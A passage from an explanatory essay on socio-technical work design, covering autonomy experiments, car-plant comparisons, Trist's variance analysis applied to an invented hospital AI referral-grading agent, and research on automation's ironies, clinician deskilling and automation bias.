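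Kelly could fairly argue that pay started these changes. But the operators could respond to the new incentive only because they were able to deal with the faults. The later gain also suggests that they learned something, since effort alone would more likely have led to faster repairs. Separating the two explanations would have required a second line with the new pay and the old restrictions, a combination that was also missing at the coal face.

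### When operators handle the faults

*Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance* (Wall, Corbett and colleagues, 1990) comes closer to testing the interaction itself. It compared two ways of dividing the work on computer-controlled assembly machines. Under specialist control, operators ran and watched the machines and called an engineer when something went wrong. Under operator control, they dealt with most problems themselves. Switching to operator control reduced downtime, especially on high-variance machines, whose operation often departed from what was expected. The operators also found the work more satisfying and felt less pressure, which counts against Kelly's suspicion that such gains come from working people harder.

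A hypothetical example shows why variance would matter. Suppose an engineer takes ten minutes to arrive and fix a fault that an operator could fix in two. Operator control then saves 160 minutes a shift on a machine that stops 20 times, but only eight on a machine that stops once. The benefit of organising work this way therefore depends on the technology.

This is good evidence of an interaction, but not of the trap in the worked example. Operator control seems to have helped generally, and more so on difficult machines, so a manager making one change at a time would have found the improvement. The ranking might reverse once costs are included, because a gain of eight minutes a shift may not cover the cost of training the operators.

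Autonomy can also reduce output. In *The experimental effects of autonomy on performance* (1983), four groups of undergraduates did the same three-task job with different degrees of autonomy. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more autonomy lowered the quantity of work and made no difference to its quality. Students doing a short laboratory job have little chance to learn what goes wrong or prevent it, so the result is weak evidence about a robotics line. It does show that autonomy can lower output, and that something in the work has to offset that loss.

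### NUMMI and Uddevalla

The argument over autonomy was most heated in the car industry. NUMMI, a joint venture of General Motors and Toyota in California, used a moving assembly line with short, highly standardised tasks. Workers helped write the standards and were expected to improve them. At Uddevalla in Sweden, Volvo did away with the line, and small teams assembled whole cars at their own pace. Mumford describes such group assembly as an attempt to free workers from having to keep pace with a machine.

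Paul Adler and Robert Cole argued in 1993 that NUMMI was a better model than Uddevalla. It was more productive, and they thought it was also better at learning. When a worker on a standardised line finds a quicker way to fit a part, the plant can write it into the standard for everyone to use. A team at Uddevalla might make the same discovery without sharing it or even knowing that the team next door worked differently.

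Christian Berggren replied that the comparison was unfair. Uddevalla was a young plant and still improving quickly when Volvo, which had weak sales and too much capacity, decided to close it. The plants also built different cars, and a plant looks more productive if its car is easier to build. His reply weakens the case against Uddevalla, but he doesn't answer the point about learning, which is that a plant run by autonomous teams needs some way to pass on what each team discovers.

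Standardised production has drawbacks too, even when workers help to write the standards. In *Impact of just-in-time on job content, employee attitudes and well-being*, Jackson and Martin studied the introduction of just-in-time production, in which parts arrive only as they are needed. Workers lost some control over the timing of their work and felt more pressure to produce. This makes sense because a stock of parts lets a group work ahead and then take a break, and just-in-time production removes that stock.

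The dispute damages joint optimisation less than it seems to, because both plants had fitted their technology and organisation to each other. NUMMI's workers needed authority to improve the standards, and Uddevalla's teams needed a building without an assembly line. If NUMMI performed better, one carefully matched combination outperformed another. The dispute does weaken the assumption, common among socio-technical writers, that the best match will always be the one with the most autonomous groups.

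### Conditions for success

Complementarity would help to explain why successful experiments so rarely spread. A company that copies the teams without the pay system, or the machines without the training, may end up worse off than before. Three of four major field experiments in Norway in the 1960s lasted, but Norwegian industry did not follow their example as the researchers had expected. In Sweden, managers and unions adapted the approach to their own purposes, and by 1973 Trist counted between 500 and 1,000 projects there.

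Other experiments failed to spread for reasons that had little to do with technology. In an American coal mine in the 1970s, an autonomous section did well on productivity and safety, and the mine started a second one. Several experienced men withdrew their bids for it at the last moment, so inexperienced recruits won places at the top rate of pay. The men left outside resented this, the union split, and attempts to extend the method to the whole mine failed. The work inside the sections may have been well designed, but nobody had planned how the sections would relate to the rest of the mine.

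After any failure, a consultant can always find some missing piece, such as pay, training or the support of senior managers, so the claim is testable only if she names the necessary pieces beforehand. The evidence allows the reasonably specific prediction that giving workers control should help most where faults are frequent and varied, where the workers can learn to handle them, and where doing so doesn't reduce their pay. Mumford adds that a group may have the authority to make decisions but lack the information to make them well.

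More recent work on job design has also moved away from a single best form of organisation. Morgeson and colleagues take the varied results for teams as a sign that success depends on circumstances. Similarly, according to a review for Safe Work Australia, the country's workplace safety agency, the features of a job worth changing depend partly on the organisation and partly on the workers, including their needs, preferences and abilities. This makes the advice more credible but harder to apply, since a manager has to find out how her own workplace works instead of copying a successful one.

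## How is a system designed socio-technically?

Managers who want to understand their workplace need a procedure they can follow with the people who work there. Fred Emery and the Norwegian researcher Einar Thorsrud developed one at the Hunsfoss paper and pulp mill, where an experiment in industrial democracy began in 1964. Workers, technicians and supervisors formed an "action group" to diagnose problems in their part of the mill. Trist condensed the procedure into nine steps, which start with a quick survey of the workplace and end with proposals for a new design. Designers can go back to an earlier step at any point.

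An invented example shows how the steps work. A hospital uses an AI agent to grade referrals, the letters in which general practitioners (GPs) ask a specialist to see a patient. The agent reads 200 letters a day and marks each one urgent or routine. Urgent patients wait two weeks to see the specialist, and routine patients wait twelve. The agent gets six grades wrong a day (3 per cent), marking four urgent patients as routine and two routine patients as urgent.

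### From the boundary to the variance table

The designers first decide what belongs to the system. They could draw the boundary around the referral office (the agent, the booking clerks and a nurse) or also include the GPs who write the letters and the consultants who see the patients. The team can fix a fault inside the boundary but has to negotiate over one outside it. Trist's procedure partly makes up for a boundary that is too narrow, because its later steps examine support services, suppliers, users and management policy.

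The designers then describe the work as a series of changes to the material, whether a person or a machine makes them. A letter arrives, becomes a record, receives a grade and turns into a booking. Describing the work this way stops them from assuming that today's jobs will survive.

Next they list the variances, which are departures from the expected state of the work that someone must correct for the result to be good. Most workplaces have too many to study, so the designers look for the key ones. Trist calls a variance "key" if it significantly affects the quantity or quality of the output and the operating or social costs of producing it. A wrong grade qualifies, but a misspelt street name usually doesn't. The table of variance control then records where each key variance arises, where someone notices it and who could act on it.

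| Variance | Errors a day | Where it arises | Where someone notices it now | Who could act sooner |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| The letter leaves out an important symptom | 3 | GP surgery | Consultant's clinic | The nurse, by phoning the GP |
| The agent misreads a complete letter | 2 | Agent | Consultant's clinic | The nurse, by changing the grade |
| The clinic has changed its criteria for urgency, but the agent still applies the old ones | 1 | Between clinic and office | Consultant's clinic | The nurse, by changing the grade and having someone update the agent |

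All six errors are discovered in the same place, long after they were easy to correct. Three of them also start outside the office, so a better agent might not prevent those.

### What six errors a day amount to

A consultant discovers the two patients with too high a grade after ten working days, and the four with too low a grade after 60. The most dangerous errors are therefore the last to surface. To find how many undiscovered errors there are at any time, multiply the number made each day by the days each takes to surface:

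4 × 60 + 2 × 10 = 260

At any moment, 260 patients are waiting with the wrong grade. Of these, 240 should be on the urgent list, and 200 have already waited longer than an urgent patient would.

Suppose the hospital now lets the nurse see and change the grades before the clerks book anything. If she finds all six errors the same day, the backlog of 260 never builds up, even though the agent is no more accurate.

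She has to find the errors first, though. Reading all 200 letters at two minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes, which is much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The agent could instead flag the 40 letters that are hardest for it to grade, and she could read those in two hours at three minutes each. If the flagged letters contain five of the six errors, and the error she misses gave a patient too low a grade, 60 patients will be waiting with the wrong grade at any time. She will probably also change a few grades that were right.

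Finding errors early also helps the hospital notice a repeated fault. If outdated criteria cause the agent to mark one urgent patient a day as routine, the first patient reaches a consultant after 60 working days, by which time about 60 have been misgraded. A nurse who reads the letters every day might notice the pattern within a week.

Changing a grade corrects one case but leaves its cause in place. Adding a question about the missing symptom to the GPs' referral form might prevent three errors a day without anyone having to find them. Controlling a variance at its source can therefore involve both correcting the case and removing the cause, and different people may have to do each. The nurse can overrule the agent, but perhaps only its supplier can stop it misreading letters. Safety engineers draw up similar lists in hazard analysis, but they start from the harm they want to prevent.

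### Designing and testing the job

The nurse's new task could be useful to patients and still leave the nurse with a bad job. Trist's procedure therefore includes a separate inquiry into how people see their roles and what they would like to do. Emery also identified six things people need from work, apart from pay and security: a reasonable level of demand and variety, a chance to keep learning, some decisions of their own, support and recognition, a connection between the work and their life outside it, and a desirable future. A 1976 Norwegian law gave workers the right to demand jobs that meet these needs.

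Trist concedes that the six needs are too general to guide the redesign of a job, so designers translate them into features such as a task that makes sense as a whole and knowledge of results. A nurse who only reads flagged letters has neither a whole task nor a way to learn whether she was right. The hospital could have her phone GPs about incomplete letters and hear from the consultants how the grades she changed turned out. The calls would also give the GPs a reason to write better letters.

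Some people don't want a richer job. Trist accepts this, but adds that many workers cannot know how they will feel about a redesigned job until they have tried it. He may be right, but a designer could use the same argument to dismiss any objection. A trial period with a right to return to the old job would let workers judge the new job from experience and still reject it.

Trist's steps end with proposals, so the hospital must add a test. For a month, the nurse could grade a random sample of letters without seeing the agent's grades, and a consultant could settle any disagreements. This would show whether the flagged letters contain most of the errors. If they don't, the designers go back to the variance table.

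### The principles of Cherns and Clegg

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, published nine principles of socio-technical design in 1976. The best known is minimal critical specification, which means that designers should specify only what is essential and leave the rest to the workers. Mumford credits the idea to the researcher Herbst, who wanted employers to tell workers what to do but not how to do it.

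In the referral office, the nurse must see the flagged letters before the clerks book appointments, and she must record every grade she changes. She can decide what order to read the letters in and whether to share the reading with a colleague. A rule that two nurses must read from nine until eleven would fail the first morning one of them was ill. Specifying only what is essential also keeps options open for future job-holders and for events nobody foresaw, according to STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD*.

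It is hard to decide what is essential, since a hospital's lawyer and its nurses would probably draw up very different lists. One workable test is to ask what would go wrong if two shifts did the same step differently. The criteria for urgency need a fixed rule, because two patients with the same symptoms should get the same grade, but the order of reading can be left to each shift. The principle also assumes that whoever fills in the gaps has good judgement, which may be less safe to assume of a machine than of a nurse.

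The variance table helps designers apply Cherns's "socio-technical criterion", under which they should eliminate variances where they can and otherwise have people control them as close to their origin as possible. The group that meets a problem should solve it without waiting for a supervisor. The assembly-machine study by Wall, Corbett and colleagues supports this rule, at least where faults are frequent.

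Local control depends on several of the other principles. People need more skills than the daily routine requires, so they can cope with surprises. Information should go first to those who will act on it, so the nurse should see the error figures before her manager does. Managers must also act in ways that support the new arrangement. If they judge the nurse only by how many letters she clears, she will soon stop phoning GPs.

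*An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (Xu and Gao, 2024) notes that Cherns's 1987 revision of the 1976 list added a separate principle on power and authority, and another on how to organise the transition to the new system. The principle on power was an important addition because a nurse who spots a wrong grade but has to email the IT department to change it doesn't control the variance.

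The number of principles has grown since then, and a more recent review cited by Xu and Gao arrived at 20. A long list is a useful reminder, but it helps less when two principles conflict. For example, if five nurses each control variances at the source, they may apply the urgency criteria in five different ways.

In 2000, C. W. Clegg set out seven broader "meta-principles", and *Designing Socio-Technical Systems* (McKay, Davis and colleagues, 2020) uses them as the framework for a design process. Designers should treat the system as a whole, recognise that their own values influence the result, and meet the needs of the business, its users and their managers. Design is also a long social process that involves choices, and the right choice depends on circumstances. These principles are hard to disagree with, which limits their use as instructions, but they require designers to acknowledge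 that they are making choices.

One of those choices is how to divide the work between people and machines. McKay and colleagues describe three approaches. In the substitution approach, designers give each task to whichever does it better, and the division usually stays fixed. In the left-over approach, they automate everything they can and give people the rest. In the complementary approach, tasks can move between person and machine as conditions change. A left-over design would give the nurse only the letters that the agent can't read, while a complementary one might let her take over all of a clinic's letters in the week its criteria change.

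McKay and colleagues warn that designers often make this decision early on without noticing. They want designers to compare the alternatives openly, and suggest using computer simulations in which simulated people follow rules and react to each other. Their example is a restaurant, where the waiting and kitchen teams depend on each other. A simulation can reveal a bottleneck before anyone buys equipment. However, it can include only the behaviour its makers know about, so an unwritten rule about who works at Christmas would probably be missing.

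### ETHICS

Mumford turned socio-technical ideas into ETHICS (Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems), a method for introducing computer systems. She had spent much of the 1970s helping clerical workers reorganise their jobs around new systems for accounts, invoicing and stock control. Gordon Baxter describes the method in a chapter of the *Socio Technical Systems Engineering Handbook* from LSCITS, a British research project on complex IT systems.

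The designers first diagnose needs for both efficiency and job satisfaction, and set objectives for each. They then develop alternative strategies and choose the one that best meets both sets of objectives. Next, they design the system in detail, implement it and, once it has settled in, evaluate it. The designers identify the technical and organisational options at the same time, since each set usually limits the other.

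The hospital might consider whether the agent should only suggest grades or assign them, and whether the nurse can change grades or only consultants can. The designers would judge each of the four combinations as a whole instead of testing one change at a time.

The method helps less when the objectives conflict. One combination might process all the letters by noon but bore the nurses, while another takes until three o'clock and gives them a job they like. Someone still has to decide whether the better job justifies the three-hour delay. According to Baxter, one general problem with socio-technical methods is that they lack agreed criteria for success, partly because it is hard to say how to evaluate the social side.

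Mumford reports that socio-technical designers monitored both efficiency and the quality of working life. But she admits that few of the companies that tried to change their procedures and cultures in this way had any long-term success. ETHICS is still used outside computer projects. In *Exploring barriers to effective organisational change using combined approach*, for example, Ojukwu and Bednar combined it with Soft Systems Methodology, a method for problems that people see differently, to investigate what hinders change.

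### Participation with and without power

Cherns's first principle, compatibility, is that the way people design a system should match its aims. The STS Roundtable quotes him as saying that if a company wants employees to take part in decisions, it must give them "the opportunity to participate in the design of jobs they are to perform". Leeds University Business School's *Socio-technical systems theory* gives a more practical reason for participation, which is that nobody can understand the whole system without help from people in its different parts. It counts all key stakeholders as "users", which in the hospital would presumably include patients and GPs as well as the nurse.

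Critics often object that participation may amount to consultation, in which employees give their views and managers do what they had already planned. Mumford's survey of several countries gives the critics some support. Managers started most American projects without involving workers or unions, and most unions suspected that the aim was to weaken them or get more work out of their members. French unions had similar fears. In West Germany, elected works councils had real power over reorganisations, but foreign consultants complained that this left out shop-floor workers.

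Consultation can improve a design even if the people consulted have no vote on it. A nurse who explains how GPs phrase their letters, for example, makes the agent more useful. But people have less reason to share what they know if they expect managers to ignore them or use the information to cut jobs.

Some employees had a decisive say. Trist reports that workers' representatives at Alcan's plant in Arvida, Canada, helped shape a proposal for autonomous groups, which the division's workforce then decided to accept. In Sweden, unions could pressure managers who made too little progress. A simple way to distinguish the two kinds of participation is to ask whether the participants could have stopped the project.

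Employees also need enough power to keep an arrangement going. Trist's research centre studied a very large organisation that had set up 90 work teams over ten years, and found that only two still existed. Recession layoffs had broken up some teams, but another main reason was lack of support from the wider organisation. A team faded away when the person who had started it left, however well it had done economically.

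### Eight heuristics and their revision for AI

In 2022, Thomas Herrmann and two colleagues tried to develop a better-supported list of design principles. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) describes their method. They collected 173 items from 17 papers on socio-technical design and five related fields, including job design and privacy, and grouped them into 13 categories. They then tried to assign 306 problems from 13 cases, in settings such as health care, manufacturing and education, to these categories. They looked for problems that fitted no category and for categories that overlapped, and arrived at eight heuristics, or rules of thumb.

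Only one of the 13 cases involved problems with AI, so Herrmann later revised the heuristics. He searched for guidelines on human-centred AI, narrowed 795 publications to 13, and added five more from their reference lists. From these 18 papers he extracted 44 points, which he used to extend the original eight heuristics.

| Heuristic | What the revision adds for AI |
|---|---|
| People can see how the work is going and get feedback on it | They can see which contributions came from AI and ask colleagues to explain them |
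| People can vary how they do the work, so that the system evolves | Teams decide when to use AI and can interrupt it temporarily |
| The system supports communication | People know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine |
| People get the information they need for the task | They can trace AI output to its sources, and privacy rules cover the training data |
| Effort and benefit are in balance | The effort of overseeing AI counts as effort |
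| Demands, skills and technology fit each other | The organisation helps people gain the skills to oversee AI and avoid bias |
| The division of tasks is efficient and serves whole goals | Comparisons of efficiency include training, retraining and control |
| Technology and resources support reliable work | People can take over from AI and find the training data that caused an error |

The revision is most useful where it treats requirements that seem technical as organisational. A nurse who doesn't understand a grade may get little help from the agent's explanation, and Herrmann would also give her a data analyst or medical specialist to ask. He warns that completely stopping an automated process can be dangerous if not everyone involved knows it has stopped, and he prefers brief, easily reversed interruptions.

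The original eight heuristics have better evidence behind them than most such lists, because the researchers who developed them checked them against 306 problems from actual workplaces. They mainly checked whether the heuristics covered those problems. This doesn't show that designers who use the heuristics produce better systems, or even find more faults, than designers who don't. It also wasn't an independent test, because the researchers used the same problems to refine the categories. The AI revision has weaker support, since it is based on other people's guidelines and Herrmann reports no comparable check against problems with AI. He also suspects that the list needs a ninth heuristic to protect people outside the system, such as patients, from unfair treatment.

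### Putting human needs first

Xu and Gao change the theory more in their framework for intelligent socio-technical systems. They replace joint optimisation with "human-centered joint optimization", in which designers consider human well-being and values as well as the system's performance. Their other eight principles include human leadership when people and AI work together, final human authority over shared decisions, and explanations that users can understand.

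They apply the principles at four levels: a person working with an AI system, an organisation, an "ecosystem" of connected systems and organisations, and society. They argue that the best design for each part may not be best for the whole. For instance, the referral office could reduce its errors by having the agent send back every incomplete letter, but GPs would have more work and some patients would wait longer. This would already count as an exported variance in Trist's procedure, but a designer who had drawn the system's boundary tightly might miss it.

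"First" is ambiguous when human needs and performance conflict. Designers might reject any combination that falls below a minimum standard for the people involved, then choose the most productive of the rest. Or they might give human needs extra weight, in which case a large enough gain in output could still justify a miserable job. Xu and Gao define the principle as optimising both subsystems "to empower human capabilities and enhance overall performance", which fits either reading. They also refer to "humans" as though everyone had the same needs, although a design that suits the nurse may not suit the patient.

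Xu and Gao say that traditional practice usually fitted the social system to a technology that was already in place. This fairly describes some projects, such as the reorganisation around automatic looms in Ahmedabad, but not ETHICS. They based their own framework on a literature review and a comparison of AI with other technology. They apply it to the field of human-centred AI in what they call a case study, but they don't test it in a workplace. They acknowledge that the principles still need validation.

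### Why few engineers use these methods

In 2010, Baxter and the software engineer Ian Sommerville asked why so few people practised socio-technical design even though, in their view, its benefits were widely acknowledged. Baxter's chapter in the LSCITS handbook lists several reasons. Writers disagree about what a socio-technical system is, and the methods give little help with drawing a system's boundaries or identifying the people who should take part. Humanistic values can seem incompatible with managerial ones. The methods are also more useful for analysing existing systems than for working out how to build new ones.

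Defenders can answer some of these criticisms. A project team can agree on its own definitions and boundary, as the hospital's designers would have to. But if every team uses its own, researchers will find it hard to compare results, which weakens the evidence for the approach. The criticism that the methods only analyse is less fair to ETHICS, which includes design and implementation, though it doesn't specify what code a programmer should write.

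Socio-technical methods also went out of fashion after managers turned to lean production and business process re-engineering in the late 1980s. The older methods seemed unable to deal with the new ways of working. Alter (2019), in *Applying Socio-technical Thinking in the Competitive, Agile, Lean, Data-Driven World*, likewise argues that the traditional approach needs updating.

Baxter and Sommerville propose "socio-technical systems engineering", which adds two kinds of activity to ordinary engineering. The University of St Andrews' *Socio-technical Systems*, a reading list with abstracts, calls them "sensitisation and awareness" and "constructive engagement". Baxter's chapter describes the first as making people alert to each other's concerns, and the second as building socio-technical thinking into software development and organisational change. The teams responsible for development and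 change often have different backgrounds and need to coordinate their work regularly. The proposal is sensible because engineers can keep the methods they already use.

They listed cost-effective use of the approach among the problems for future research. Whether it is cost-effective probably depends on scale. If eight people at the hospital met for six half-days of four hours each, they would spend 192 hours on the analysis. If the new design then saved an hour a day, the hospital would recover that time in 192 working days. A small clinic with ten referrals a day might never recover it.

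Who pays for those meetings may matter as much as how much they cost. A supplier that receives its fee when the agent goes live has little reason to pay for them, because errors that surface twelve weeks later harm the hospital and its patients rather than the supplier. The hospital could address this by tying part of the fee to the performance of the whole referral office.

### Systems that change after the design is settled

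A variance table can become outdated because the supplier may update the agent's underlying model, and some systems also adapt as people use them. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, accepts that these changes limit how far managers can control AI through rules issued from above and can create unwanted variances, but adds that some of the unexpected behaviour could lead to improvements.

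Socio-technical designers can reply that they never expected a design to be final. Under Cherns's principle of incompletion, design never stops, because new demands and conditions keep arising. But while a factory usually has some warning of new machinery, a hospital may not know that its agent has changed. Continual redesign therefore requires a way to detect such changes.

The hospital could keep a set of old referrals with grades that consultants have agreed, and run the agent on them after every update. The set would have to be large. With 200 letters and a true error rate of 3 per cent, the agent could easily make anywhere from two to ten errors by chance, so a rise to 4 per cent would be hard to detect. With 2,000 letters, it would normally make between 45 and 75 errors, and a rise to 4 per cent would produce about 80. Even then, the test would miss a change in how GPs write their letters.

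Herrmann says an organisation can deal with imperfect AI either by using only systems that have proved highly reliable, or by using less reliable ones and making up for their weaknesses with strict human oversight. He sees the second strategy as a way for people to keep using and developing their skills. To make it work, he would "keep the organisation in the loop", meaning that specialists interpret the AI's output together and adjust both the work and the rules for improving the system. He describes ten ways of doing this, based on two case studies of AI that predicts when machines will need maintenance, and presents them as possible variations rather than best practice.

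For the hospital, the second strategy means relying on the nurse to keep spotting errors month after month, even though the agent gets 97 of every 100 grades right.

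## What happens to the people left to supervise an automated system?

As an AI agent improves, the nurse supervising it finds less to correct, so she has less practice when something does go wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automating a process can add to its operators' difficulties instead of removing them.

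### Bainbridge's ironies

She starts with the left-over approach to dividing work, in which a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can. This may leave the operators with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". They also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make a few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Novices overshoot, and the output swings above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a novice again. He will probably have to take over because something unusual has happened, so he will need more skill than usual despite being out of practice.

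Operators also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves, because people learn this mainly by acting on the plant and seeing the result, and they remember best what they use often. They need to know the plant's current state as well. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone responding to an alarm may have to act at once. Bainbridge mentions a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

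Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of attention, held that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Even a perfectly alert operator can't reliably check a computer's decisions if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than people do. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can judge whether a decision looks acceptable, but when she disagrees with the computer, she has no good way to tell which of them is right.

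The argument applies only partly to the referral office. Letters can wait while the nurse phones a GP, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they had time. But the nurse's judgement may still fade, and if the agent grades better than she does, she may struggle to know when to overrule it.

Bainbridge also saw that supervising a machine can be a bad job, boring but carrying a lot of responsibility. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Switching to manual may have looked like disobedience, but it gave the operators practice. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to the field of human factors,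 which tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability even though procedures, training and automation depend on it.

### How automation changes the remaining work

When the agent takes over 160 easy letters a day, the nurse's work on the other 40 may change too, because the easy letters helped her learn what an ordinary referral looks like. In the invented office, the agent grades 3 per cent of all letters wrongly, but one in eight of the flagged letters. If she reads only the flagged letters, she may come to distrust the agent more than its overall error rate warrants, or lose her sense of what counts as unusual.

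Automation also creates work. Bainbridge describes a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. In other experiments, people did better by hand on a single control task but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think.

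To work out the new job, a manager therefore has to consider what the person learned from the automated tasks and what checking will add to the job, as well as which tasks have been removed.

### When the automation fails

Bainbridge's argument suggests that more automation should improve performance while the machine works and worsen it after the machine fails. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees from least to most automated and correlated that ranking with the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means a measure always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

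| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit Bainbridge's argument, but the individual results varied. Four of the 11 experiments on awareness found no effect, and two found that awareness improved with automation. The correlations also show only how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much. A manager deciding whether to automate needs to know the size of both effects and how often the machine will fail.

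Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the risk rises most sharply when a machine goes from analysing information to choosing the action. Among six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after failure was −0.90, but only two of them measured that performance, and both came from the same research group. The finding is plausible, since people who choose an action have a reason to keep track of the situation, but two experiments are not much evidence for a design rule.

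Most of the experiments used students, who had no long-established skill to lose. Jamieson and Skraaning also prefer to draw design principles from what happens in complex work systems rather than use experiments to predict performance in them, because they consider those systems essentially unpredictable.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Better evidence about established skills comes from doctors. During a colonoscopy, an AI system can mark possible polyps on the screen. Clinics measure quality partly by the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

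Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The fall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

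The result also casts doubt on how researchers usually measure the benefit of AI. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, 2.9 points more than without it. A trial comparing only those two groups would show an improvement. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the doctors' rate before AI was introduced, though after adjustment that difference could be due to chance.

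Something other than lost skill may have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Different patients or busier clinics could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Detection fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway.

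Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill, especially as they did nearly half of the later examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. If so, they may have changed their habits without losing the underlying ability. This would still harm patients, but it would need a different remedy.

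Two other studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, in 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not fall. The doctors who had found the most adenomas before the installation kept their higher detection rates.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. As a substitute for counting adenomas, they measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The rate for experienced doctors was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from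 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. After adjustment, their final rate did not differ significantly from the first, so using AI did not harm their unaided performance or clearly lead to lasting learning.

The Norwegian trial weakens the case for rapid skill loss but doesn't disprove it. Its margin of error for experienced doctors allows a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the fall in Poland. If their skill dipped when they lost the AI and then recovered with practice, an average over the whole final phase could hide the dip. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in that phase, one of them only 14.

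*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on the question only in the Polish study, which it treats as an early signal. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the findings inconsistent. Hospitals have reason to monitor how well their doctors perform without AI, but not to assume that AI has already made them worse.

### Automation bias

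A person can also make worse decisions while the machine is running. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. A nurse commits an error of commission if she accepts a routine grade despite an alarming symptom in the letter, and an error of omission if she misses an urgent letter because the agent didn't flag it.

Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that suggest how this happens. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them find polyps. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Research on drivers is less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more under partial automation,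 while others did not.

People can also trust a machine too little, so they need to know when to follow it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

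In one experimental design, people recognising birds were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. In the same design, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right only 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. The AI helped people with the reviews, but they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If that is right, a supervisor who loses skill will also become worse at deciding when to intervene.

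The comparison is demanding because an employer has to know in advance whether the person or the AI is better. Average accuracy also treats all errors alike. A nurse who introduces several harmless errors but prevents one death lowers the office's accuracy and may still be worth employing. The experiments often used artificial tasks and older AI systems, and their results varied widely. As AI improves, though, more workplace tasks will probably resemble the hotel-review task, where human involvement lowered accuracy.

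### The arithmetic of review

Even when a reviewer never spoils a correct decision, a more accurate machine can let more errors through. The number that slip past depends on how many cases there are (N), the share that the machine gets wrong (e) and the share of those errors that the reviewer catches (c):

errors that slip through = N × e × (1 − c)

In an invented example, an organisation's first system handles 1,000 cases and gets 5 per cent wrong, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors. A better system then handles 10,000 cases and gets only 0.5 per cent wrong. The reviewer now meets an error once in 200 cases instead of once in 20, so her attention drifts and she catches only 30 per cent of them.

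First system: 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10

Second system: 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.70 = 35

The rate of uncorrected errors has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent, but their number has risen from 10 to 35. Both systems make 50 errors, because the new one errs a tenth as often but handles ten times as many cases. The number of uncorrected errors has risen only because the reviewer now misses 70 per cent of errors instead of 20 per cent.

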